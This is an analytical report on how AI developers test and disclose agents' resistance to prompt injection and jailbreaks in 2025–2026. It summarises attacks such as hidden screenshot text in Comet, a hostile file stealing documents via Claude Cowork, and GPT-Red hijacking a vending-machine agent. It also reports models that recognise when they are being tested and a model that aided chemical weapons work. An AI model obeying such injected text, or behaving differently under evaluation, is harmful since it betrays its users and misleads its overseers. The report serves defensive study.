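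Anthropic used benchmarks from Gray Swan to compare Claude with rival models, which its own tests don't do. The first, ART, had 19 scenarios and covered only attacks through tools. Anthropic retired it once its models had little room left to improve on it. The replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, came from Gray Swan, UK AISI, CAISI and several developers.

Contestants tried to make leading models cause irreversible harm, such as stealing data or moving money, in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and computer use. Anthropic reports that it selected 1,130 of the submitted attacks that worked well across several models. The benchmark uses these attacks to measure how likely an attacker is to succeed within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

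Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% within 15 for Opus 4.8. Among rivals, Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%, and OpenAI's best GPT-5.6 model had a rate of 20.0%. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards but tested the rivals through their public services, which may have had some, so the comparison may have disadvantaged Claude in that respect.

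There are two reasons for caution about the ranking. First, Anthropic's "we" leaves it unclear who chose the attacks, and a company that ranks itself against rivals should ideally have no part in choosing them. Second, Anthropic said in February that it had no access to the older benchmark's scenarios, which prevented it from training on the answers, but it said nothing similar about the new benchmark in July. Neither point suggests that the results are wrong, and the gap between 2.0% and 16.5% is large.

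The 2.0% is not a general success rate for attacks on Opus 5. In the same card, Shade broke the model in 13 of 40 coding scenarios, or 32.5%, when it had 200 attempts and no safeguards to get past. Anthropic had held a one-week bug bounty for Opus 4.8, in which people competed for prizes by attacking the models live. It was still preparing the Opus 5 bounty when the card came out, so the card has no results from such a contest for the new model.

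A model with a good benchmark score can also be weak elsewhere. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. The July card shows that 29.7% of the red teamers' browser attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards, almost as many as against Opus 4.8. Auto mode stopped all of them, but a developer who chose the model for its benchmark score and built a browser agent without auto mode would have had a more vulnerable agent than they expected.

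Results for later models are better still. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the system card*, an outside review, found that resistance to prompt injection had improved again, though Mythos 5.1 was relatively prone to accepting claims of authorisation that it could not verify. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reported an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5.5, released in September. The rate for Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, was 7.1%, compared with 83.2% for its predecessor.

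The 7.1% average for Haiku 5.5 combines 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tools and 24.4% for computer use. Anthropic sells the model partly for browser use, and a customer might well look at the average and overlook the 24.4%. When Shade attacked the same model on the desktop, fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeded. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is at most about 1.5%. The Gray Swan contestants' attacks succeeded roughly 16 times as often. Their scenarios may have been harder, or Anthropic's newer models may have become good at resisting Shade in particular, since Gray Swan trained it against earlier versions of Claude.

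Anthropic's models have not improved as much at refusing misuse as they have at resisting prompt injection. On a set of 112 computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 refused 88.3% of harmful requests, such as requests to collect people's data without permission. On what appears to be the same test, Opus 5.5 refused 79.5%. Anthropic also disclosed in the Opus 4.6 card that a newer test had found the model more open to misuse when it operated a desktop, and that it had knowingly supported work on chemical weapons in small ways.

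### Was Anthropic alone?

After the Opus 4.6 card came out, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had broken down its attack success rates by surface, number of attempts and safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google had not. It compared the card with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card, which contained benchmark scores, and Google's Gemini 3 card, which described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates. The contrast was fair for those three documents, and it was useful because someone choosing an agent can do much more with "57.1% within 200 attempts" than with "our most secure model yet".

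VentureBeat was wrong, however, to write that nobody had quantified prompt injection before. OpenAI had published Operator's failure rates with and without mitigations in January 2025, and separate scores for ChatGPT agent's text and visual browsers that July. CAISI had compared results for one attempt with results for 25. Anthropic itself had published attack success rates since February 2025, and its Opus 4.5 card gave results for 1 and 200 attempts less than three months before the card VentureBeat praised. By February 2026, Anthropic stood out because it kept publishing several of these breakdowns together, so readers could check one claim against another.

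The VentureBeat article also linked the finding that persistent attackers succeed more than half the time to a flaw in Claude Cowork, where the security firm PromptArmor had used a hostile file in a connected folder to steal a user's documents. The rate doesn't apply to that attack, because it came from attacks on a desktop's graphical interface with Opus 4.6, while PromptArmor's attack used a file and worked against Haiku and Opus 4.5.

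## February 2026: what outside counts of agent disclosures found

In February 2026, academic researchers published *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covered 30 agents from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and Perplexity as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. This was a much wider comparison than VentureBeat's, which used cards from three companies. The index recorded what each developer had made public and found that most had published little about safety.

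The researchers' counts show how unusual OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents were. They are weak evidence of how well anyone tested an agent, because the researchers mostly recorded whether a developer had disclosed something and rarely how much work the disclosure was based on.

### How the researchers chose and described the agents

The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for significant AI agents, which produced 95 candidates. They checked this list against other directories and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. To get into the Index, a product had to pass three tests as of 31 December 2025:

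- **Agency.** It had to meet all four parts of the Index's definition of an agent. For example, it had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and change things on a computer.
- **Impact.** It needed at least 10,000 online searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry and safety groups.
- **Practicality.** It had to be public, general-purpose and usable without programming skills.

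The final 30 consisted of 12 chat products with tools, 5 agents that work mainly in a browser or on a device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, on subjects ranging from price to safety testing. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, which helped keep the standard consistent, and a colleague reviewed every entry. The researchers used public sources and did not test the agents. "None found" meant they found no public information, while "None" meant they had confirmed there was nothing to find.

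On 12 December 2025, the researchers sent the companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% of the companies replied, with substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. The Christmas holidays fell within this period, which probably reduced the number of replies. For most products, "None found" therefore reflects only the researchers' own search, which the company did not confirm.

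### The main results

| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Agents with an agent-specific system card | 4 of 30 |
| Agents with no disclosed internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
| Safety fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |
| All fields with no public information | 227 of 1,350 |
| Agents at "frontier" autonomy that disclosed agentic safety evaluations | 4 of 13 |

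The eight safety fields were empty 56% of the time, compared with about 17% for all fields. Developers were much more willing to publish a product's price and features than its test results.

The 56% is slightly too high. One of the eight safety fields is for known incidents, and the researchers seem to have counted an agent with no known incidents as missing information. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information in all eight fields, partly because its role in a cyber espionage campaign counted as an incident. ChatGPT agent had information in the other seven fields and "None found" for incidents. Only eight agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, so as many as 22 of the 135 gaps may mean only that the researchers found no reported problem. Leaving this field out would lower the share to about 54%, which is still more than half.

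The count of four system cards is less reliable. The four are for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But in a case study in the same paper, the researchers counted only two, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The difference seems to be whether an addendum to a model's card, or a section of one, counts as a card for the agent.

The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. It comes from the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which lists the same four products but doesn't define "frontier" autonomy. The Index rates autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only watches. It rates Gemini at L1 to L2, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use has no separate entry among the 30. It is hard to see why either would be among the 13 most autonomous agents.

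Some of the numbers also changed. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gave 198 empty fields, while the paper and the website now give 227. In the release, browser agents were missing the most safety information, at 64%, just ahead of business platforms at 63%. In the paper, business platforms are missing more, at 66% compared with 60% for browser agents. The ranking means little because there are only five browser agents, so a single field moves their figure by 2.5 percentage points.

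The release described developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices. That claim goes further than the method supports, because the researchers could not know which companies had tested their agents privately.

### Why the two editions do not show a trend

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems available in 2024, with 33 fields for each. Disclosure seems at first to have improved a lot over the following year.

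| | First edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Disclosed internal safety evaluations | 5 (7.5%) | 5 (17%) |
| Disclosed external safety testing | 6 (9%) | 7 (23%) |
| Developers that responded | 36% | 23% |

Both disclosure rates more than doubled, mostly because the denominator fell from 67 systems to 30. The number of systems with disclosures barely changed.

The researchers had also changed their criteria for including systems. Of the 67 systems in the first edition, 18 came from academic projects, and many were specialised coding tools. The second edition excluded tools that could only write code and required that either the product be popular or its developer be important. Large AI companies publish the most about safety, so a list with more of them will have a higher disclosure rate even if no company has changed its behaviour. The researchers also kept only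 nine fields unchanged between the editions. Measuring a trend would require following the same products, or at least applying the same criteria and definitions in both years.

### What a single field leaves out

The 2025 edition replaced the first edition's three fields for external red teaming with a single field for all third-party testing. The researchers were instructed to record the scope of the testing and the organisations involved, but non-empty fields in the Index average 14 words.

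The table compares the ChatGPT agent entry with the Index's entries on *ChatGPT*, *Codex*, *Claude Code*, *Gemini* and *Comet*.

| Product | Third-party testing in the entry | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | SecureBio, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and METR | GPT-5, the underlying model |
| ChatGPT agent | SecureBio | What a helpful-only version could do |
| Codex | Irregular | Hacking ability |
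| Claude Code | A Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5, the underlying model |
| Gemini | Unnamed "external raters" | The Gemini app, with no results |
| Comet | None found | |

None of these entries gives the testers' hours, lists what they didn't test, or describes a configuration beyond the name of the model or product. Four organisations' tests of GPT-5 and one sentence about unnamed raters both count as information about third-party testing. The researchers may not have settled on a rule for what counts. They wrote that 23 agents had no such information, which leaves seven that did, but elsewhere in the paper they counted third-party testing for only three (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex).

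Configuration was a problem in the first edition too. Casper and colleagues gave each named system one entry, even if it had several releases or could run on different companies' models. This kept the project manageable but left out the information a reader would need to match a test to a product.

Short entries can also make a developer look worse than it is. The entry for ChatGPT agent omits UK AISI and FAR.AI, which both tested the agent. It also lists "None found" for incidents, although OpenAI had disclosed in September 2025 that CAISI found a way to hijack the agent. Reading a single card closely gives a better picture. In its review of the ChatGPT agent card, AI Lab Watch named both groups and asked how hard it would be to find more vulnerabilities after OpenAI had fixed the ones the testers found, which can't be learned from a count of disclosures.

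The Index still shows which companies published nothing, which is a large part of what a customer might want to know, but not whether the other companies had tested the product they were selling.

### Can a model's card cover the agent?

The researchers kept their correspondence with companies confidential, so any objections the companies raised are not public. The companies could fairly object that a model's card may already cover the agent that runs on it.

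OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), for example, covers GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex. It describes both the model's safety training and product-level protections such as sandboxing, which confines the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer. Anthropic's cards give separate attack success rates for browser, coding and desktop use, with and without safeguards. A customer would gain little if these companies copied the same results into a separate document for each product.

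The objection holds only when the card identifies the product and its safeguards. Atlas users, for example, could not learn from the July card for ChatGPT agent how the agent would behave in their own browser. Staufer and colleagues argue that an agent's safety also depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies, so tests of the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

The objection to the Index's totals is also weaker than it may seem, because the researchers often accepted model cards. Their instructions excluded evaluations of the model alone unless these were "properly contextualized", yet the internal safety results in the ChatGPT, Claude Code and Gemini entries all come from cards for the underlying models. If the researchers had applied the rule more strictly, they would probably have found more than 25 agents without any results.

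Companies that sell agent-building platforms have a different defence, which is that they can't test every agent their customers might build. HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, lets customers create agents from templates and choose whether actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues report that a firm called PacketLabs had done penetration testing, meaning an authorised attempt to break in, but that HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. HubSpot could still have published results for its own templates with approvals on, which is the default.

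### Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use

Google released this model to developers in October 2025. It works in the same loop of screenshots and commands as Anthropic's computer use. Google built it from Gemini 2.5 Pro and trained it mainly for web browsers, and had not yet optimised it to control a whole desktop.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) is one of the four cards the Index counted as agent-specific. Its brief account of red teaming says that "specialist teams" tried to find weaknesses and check that the model followed Google's policies. Google also used evaluators who were independent of the team that built the model, and its internal safety, security and responsibility staff took part in development. The card mentions no outside red teamers. It also omits the number of testers, their hours and attempts, the version they attacked, the websites or accounts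 they used, and what they found.

Google wrote that results from some of its internal safety evaluations were "listed below", but the text that follows describes three kinds of risk and the protections against them without giving any results. Google listed prompt injection under "intentional adversarial misuse of the model". Anthropic had similarly confused it with misuse by the user in its 2024 addendum.

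Google's protections sound reasonable. A monitoring system was meant to block forbidden actions and dangerous sites, and to require confirmation before steps such as making a payment or sending a message. Google's terms also prohibited developers from bypassing required confirmations. But Google did not publish how often the system requested confirmation when it should have, or how often an attack got past it. OpenAI had published comparable figures for Operator nine months earlier.

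Google was much more open about the model's abilities. The card gives scores on three benchmarks and identifies who measured each one. An outside company, Browserbase, got lower scores than the official leaderboards on both web benchmarks (65.7% against 69.0%, and 79.9% against 88.9%), and Google published both sets. A companion document, *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (Google DeepMind, 2025), describes the environments, prompts and methods. Google explained that computer-use evaluations are sensitive to the agent's environment and instructions. Red teaming is too, so Google had the same good reason to describe the setup of the attacks.

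Most of the card's safety evidence comes from ethics and safety evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google completed before the new model's extra training in controlling a screen. Those evaluations may be a fair guide to what the new model knows, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would obey an instruction hidden in a web page while logged in to someone's account.

Google also declared the model out of scope for its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced AI. It said developers could use the model only through the computer-use tool, which limited it to controlling browsers and mobile interfaces. This argument is plausible for biological weapons, because Google had already assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that it did not reach the relevant threshold, and learning to control an interface is unlikely to change that. The argument is less convincing for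 hacking, since an attacker can do a good deal of damage through a browser. Anthropic had made a similar case for computer use in 2024, but it discussed each danger separately, whereas Google covered them all in one sentence.

Google drew no conclusion in the card about how well the safeguards worked, so it can't be accused of claiming too much. However, a developer reading the card would learn what Google was worried about and what it had built in response, but couldn't tell whether any of it worked.

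Google later built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash and said it had trained the model against prompt injection. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that no published research or red-team results supported this.

### Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity, an AI search company, released the Comet browser on 9 July 2025. It advertised Comet for jobs such as sorting an inbox, ordering groceries and tracking finances. The Index rated Comet's autonomy at L4 to L5 because the agent kept working without asking for approval after a user gave it a task.

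Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results, third-party tests or benchmark scores for Comet. They searched public sources up to the end of 2025, nearly six months after the launch, so Perplexity probably published none of these at launch either. It may well have tested the browser privately. The Index records that Perplexity had protections against prompt injection and a programme for reporting bugs, and Perplexity also published research on defending browser agents. But the researchers found no description of how it had evaluated Comet.

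Most of the public evidence about Comet's security therefore came from outsiders. Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet could treat text on a web page as instructions. Other researchers described web addresses that could make the agent extract data from connected services. Comet also reportedly had a hidden programming interface that could run commands on the user's computer, which would let an attack reach beyond the browser.

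Brave notified Perplexity of another weakness, this one involving screenshots, on 2 October and published the details on 21 October, the day OpenAI released Atlas. According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Comet's text recognition could pick up words that a person would not notice and pass them to the model with the user's question. The model could then follow those words as if the user had written them.

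Brave had a commercial reason to publicize a rival's flaws, though its researchers also said they had found a problem in another browser. These reports show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed or whether Comet was more vulnerable than Claude for Chrome. Publishing a card would not have made Comet safe, since outsiders also broke Operator and ChatGPT agent, which had cards.

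Before joining Anthropic's pilot, customers could read that roughly one in nine test attacks still worked and decide to keep their email out of it. Comet users in July had no comparable figure and had to wait for a competitor to look for problems.

### What the rules require

Neither company was breaking a disclosure law. California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models, to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one.

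Every such developer must publish basic facts, including the release date, intended uses and restrictions. According to the law firm ZwillGen, those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and whether third-party evaluators were involved. A system card can satisfy these requirements, and the law allows some redactions.

Other summaries differ on who has to report the assessments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says all frontier developers do. ZwillGen's reading looks right, because the law, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), refers to assessments under "the large frontier developer's frontier AI framework".

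SB 53 leaves most questions about an agent's red teaming unanswered, for several reasons:

- A company has to disclose whether outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to use any.
- The duty applies to the release of a model. A company that adds a mailbox connector to an existing agent, as OpenAI did with deep research, would probably not need a new report, and a company that builds an agent on someone else's model may not need one at all.
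- The assessments concern catastrophic risks, so a test of whether a web page can steal one user's emails would normally fall outside them.

Amendments proposed in 2025 for an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised the final law for lacking a strong requirement for independent verification. The audits would have made companies' claims more trustworthy, but they were meant to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so a developer whose protocol never mentioned connectors could have passed without testing one.

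The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for more detail but makes less of it public. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that make the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a model report explaining how they assessed and reduced systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. The code also calls for independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and for testing models with tools similar to those in their expected use. A regulator could therefore learn a good deal about configurations. The code calls for a public summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

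Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a company to publish the configuration in which it tested an agent product. Companies can reasonably send some details, such as a list of untested connectors, only to regulators. But regulators focused on catastrophes may never ask about a mailbox connector, and customers can't see what companies send to regulators.

Staufer and colleagues concluded that voluntary reporting seemed insufficient and that structured requirements might be needed. The effect of such requirements would depend on their wording. If a rule required developers to disclose only whether anyone had red-teamed an agent, Google could comply with its existing Gemini 2.5 Computer Use card. If the rule also required them to disclose the version attacked, the tools and safeguards that were on, and the hours spent, Google would have to add about a paragraph.

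## June to December 2026: agent testing reported in OpenAI's general model cards, and newer personal agents

California's SB 53 ties disclosure to the release of a model, and by mid-2026 OpenAI was organising its own safety documents in much the same way. It had earlier published a system card for each of Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent. Browsing the web and operating a computer had since become ordinary abilities of its main models, so it reported tests of those abilities in the models' cards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, announced better computer use for ChatGPT Work, the coding agent Codex and the API.

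Reporting agent tests in general model cards makes sense because OpenAI runs many of the same tests on each new model, so customers can see whether it is better or worse than the last one. Product cards can also become outdated, as the one for ChatGPT agent did. The drawback, which Staufer and colleagues had pointed out, is that an agent's safety also depends on the system around the model.

### One model, several products

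The best evidence of this is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, such as email, messaging and sales tools. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which are instructions telling the model when to stop and ask the user. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship from July, with GPT-6 Astra.

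| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

A page of policy instructions cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. Astra depended on the policy much less, which is an improvement, but the policy did not reduce its data leaks. These tests covered the models' own mistakes, not prompt injection, and OpenAI did not give the number of tasks.

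OpenAI supplies the default policy, but developers can customise it through the API. If a company loosens the policy to make its agent less annoying, the agent could have a failure rate that the card doesn't report.

Other safeguards vary by product too. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a system that monitors the agent for signs that it is exceeding its instructions and can pause it. For some API requests, that system can send an alert but can't stop the conversation automatically. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, had argued more broadly about GPT-5.6 that OpenAI's safeguards run on OpenAI's servers and that companies building agents must recreate equivalent controls themselves. That's somewhat overstated, since customers' requests still pass through OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI can't test the permissions that a customer gives its own agent.

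### GPT-5.6 before and after launch

OpenAI published the first version of its GPT-5.6 card on 26 June 2026, with a limited preview of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is the version for the general release on 9 July. At that point, its prompt injection results covered only known types of attack. Sol had a perfect score, to three decimal places, against attacks planted in connectors. It resisted 91% of a stronger set of attacks aimed at search and function-calling, which models use to operate tools. NeuralTrust highlighted the lower score because agents do most of their work through such tools.

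On 3 August, nearly four weeks after the general release, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that revises its attacks after seeing how the model responds. OpenAI had used a similar one on Atlas. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company trained the attacker alongside a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for making the defenders fail and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their tasks.

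The update covered direct attacks, in which GPT-Red acts as a user trying to override instructions from OpenAI or a developer, and indirect attacks, in which it controls one message that reaches the agent through a tool. Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The smaller models, Terra and Luna, failed on slightly fewer indirect attacks (3.32% and 2.94%).

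OpenAI calls both kinds prompt injection, but only the indirect kind involves a third party turning the agent against its user. The 0.05% rate is therefore weak evidence that Sol is safe to give access to a mailbox. The relevant rate, for indirect injection, is about 75 times higher.

Both figures are shares of all attempts, including GPT-Red's exploratory ones. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% success rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 18 attempts, while one with a 0.05% rate would need nearly 1,400. OpenAI's measure doesn't show in how many scenarios GPT-Red eventually succeeded.

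TechRepublic warned that the percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product. They could overstate the risk in ordinary use, because few attackers are as persistent as GPT-Red. They could also understate the risk from an attacker with different methods, because OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI tested the models in scenarios it had kept out of training, but it used the same attacker.

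### Is GPT-Red better than people?

OpenAI reported that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Both attacked GPT-5.1, an older model, in an internal copy of a published prompt injection contest. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, so the result is good evidence that it can find attacks in new ones.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or hours for either the human or the automated testing, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A program that can try thousands of variations overnight should beat a person who tries ten, even if the person has better ideas. Anthropic's view that people are better at finding creative attacks could still be right, because a program can break many scenarios without inventing a new type of attack.

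OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack a live product, an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The most harm an attacker could do depended on the agent's permissions, which a test of the model alone would not have covered.

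### Outside testing of GPT-5.6

The human testing OpenAI described for GPT-5.6 focused mostly on misuse, especially universal jailbreaks for biology and hacking. Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI did not name, worked for more than a month from 3 June. They attacked a version that behaved like the product, and they could also see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' results. OpenAI described the testers' access and the configuration better than it had for ChatGPT agent's biological red-teaming campaigns, but it did not give the number of testers, their hours or the number of problems they found.

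OpenAI wrote that it had mitigated all of the testers' findings "before launch". Testing began on 3 June and lasted more than a month, so it can't have finished by 26 June, and "launch" must mean the general release in July. Preview customers were therefore using the models while testing continued, as OpenAI had disclosed in the preview version of the card. Penligent, a site about AI security, cautioned that "mitigated" covers the attacks OpenAI received and reproduced but not every variant of them.

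UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, though it had inside information that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, and disclosed that the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI deserves credit for including these results in the card, because the sentence about the private testers would on its own have given readers a far too favorable impression.

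OpenAI also reported that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in the equivalent of an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after repairs. The second result is for that jailbreak alone, so it's a test of the repair rather than of the safeguards in general.

### What the GPT-6 Astra card added

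For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated the GPT-Red tests and added an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, the company whose tools Anthropic also used.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks (share of attempts) | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan attacks (at least one success within 15 attempts) | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Successful attacks fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's own test but only about 3 on Gray Swan's. The difference in units explains little of this gap. If attempts were independent, Gray Swan's rates of 27.0% and 8.5% within 15 attempts would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still a factor of only 3.5. The most likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI trained Astra against the kind of attack GPT-Red produces, and the improvement carried over only partly to attacks from other sources.

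OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for people who won't read the full card, describes Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol. Both tests support that, but the summary gives no figures and doesn't mention that the benchmark attacks still had roughly a one-in-twelve chance of working within 15 attempts.

OpenAI also dropped its two older prompt injection tests, one on connectors and one on search and function-calling, because recent models had saturated them. That is clearly true for connectors. Sol's 91% on the search and function-calling test doesn't look saturated. Astra presumably did much better, but OpenAI did not publish its score before retiring the test.

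It is tempting to compare the 8.5% with the 2.0% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 5 in July. Both are rates within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark that covers coding, tools and computer use. The settings differ in other ways, though:

| | OpenAI's test of Astra | Anthropic's test of Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,810, from contests up to April 2026 | 1,130, chosen because they worked on several models |
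| Safeguards | "Safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | No extra safeguards |
| Rate for GPT-5.6 | 27.0% (Sol) | 20.0% (the best GPT-5.6 model) |
| Rate for the company's new model | 8.5% | 2.0% |

The GPT-5.6 row is the most useful because it is the closest to a common baseline. OpenAI's set of attacks seems to have been harder, unless the best GPT-5.6 model in Anthropic's test wasn't Sol or the versions had different safeguards. If we scale Astra's score down by the ratio between the two GPT-5.6 scores, it is about 6.3%, still roughly three times the rate for Opus 5. This adjustment is crude, since a set of attacks can be harder for one model and easier for another. The evidence leans towards Opus 5 being more resistant, and Anthropic seems to have tested Claude without outside safeguards. To settle the question, one tester would need to run both models on the same attacks.

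OpenAI did not specify which safeguards the "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" had, or whether Sol had equivalent ones. If Sol didn't, some of the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% came from the safeguards rather than the model.

### Human testers and Astra

Four private organisations also tested Astra's safeguards against jailbreaks, and this time OpenAI reported that they had found none that met its criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work. These criteria make it clear what the testers didn't find, but how much the result shows depends on how hard they tried. OpenAI didn't disclose the organisations' names, how many testers took part, when they tested or for how many hours, or how many weaker jailbreaks they found.

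OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' policies, found new jailbreaks that elicited help with software exploits. OpenAI then added mitigations. The system therefore had vulnerabilities that at least an attacker with inside information could find, despite the outside testers' clean result.

The card's account of jailbreak red teaming does not mention a round by UK AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards every time. UK AISI may well have tested Astra's safeguards without OpenAI reporting it there, but its result would have shown most directly whether Astra was harder to break than its predecessor.

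OpenAI reported 200,000 GPU hours for "one measured portion" of its automated testing of Astra. This figure can't be compared with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6, because it is only a partial count and OpenAI said its attackers had also become more efficient.

### GPT-6.2 and a fault that the product hid

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlighted OpenAI's disclosure that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and that it had changed what they would refuse in high-risk areas to compensate. Companies don't often disclose this, and Mowshowitz praised the plain reporting, but noted that the change only partly dealt with the problem.

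He also pointed to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. That makes every simulated test of an agent a little less reliable, because a model may be more careful with a mailbox if it detects signs that the mailbox is fake.

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside tester SecureBio, gives details that model cards tend to leave out. Its timeline shows access on 26 October, preliminary findings on 30 October, updated versions on 6 November and a final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It also lists the configurations SecureBio tested: the same model with full production safeguards, with the biological classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards.

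With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening, although earlier models tested the same way had refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. The versions with production safeguards had refused throughout.

Testing only the finished product would have missed this fault, because another layer masked it. Results from the model alone would have made the product look much more dangerous than it was. The fault involved biology rather than browsing, but the same could easily happen with prompt injection, where one company's model runs behind different safeguards in different agents. The retest used the benchmark that had exposed the problem, so it shows that OpenAI fixed how those requests were handled but leaves some doubt about similar ones.

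### Dots

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working without new requests. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, uses the accounts its owner connects, and follows up by email, text message or Slack. Radware's attack on deep research depended on the user asking for a summary of the inbox, but a dot may read new messages without being asked, so an attacker no longer has to wait for that request.

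OpenAI gave Dots an appendix in the GPT-6 Astra card instead of a separate document. The recent cards listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page don't include one named for Dots, so a customer has to know which model the product runs on to find its safety tests. The appendix does cover the product itself, with its own instructions and tools. For Atlas, OpenAI had given users only a link to a different product's card.

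Several of the tests produced no failures. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, calculated with the formula for small tests with no failures.

| Test of Dots | Trials | Failures | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox containing many hostile emails | 100 runs | 0 | 3% of runs |
| One email that GPT-Red kept revising | 100 series of attempts | 0 | 3% of series |
| User's permission changed during a task | 17 | 0 | 16% |
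| Misleading notifications | 151 | 0 | 2% |

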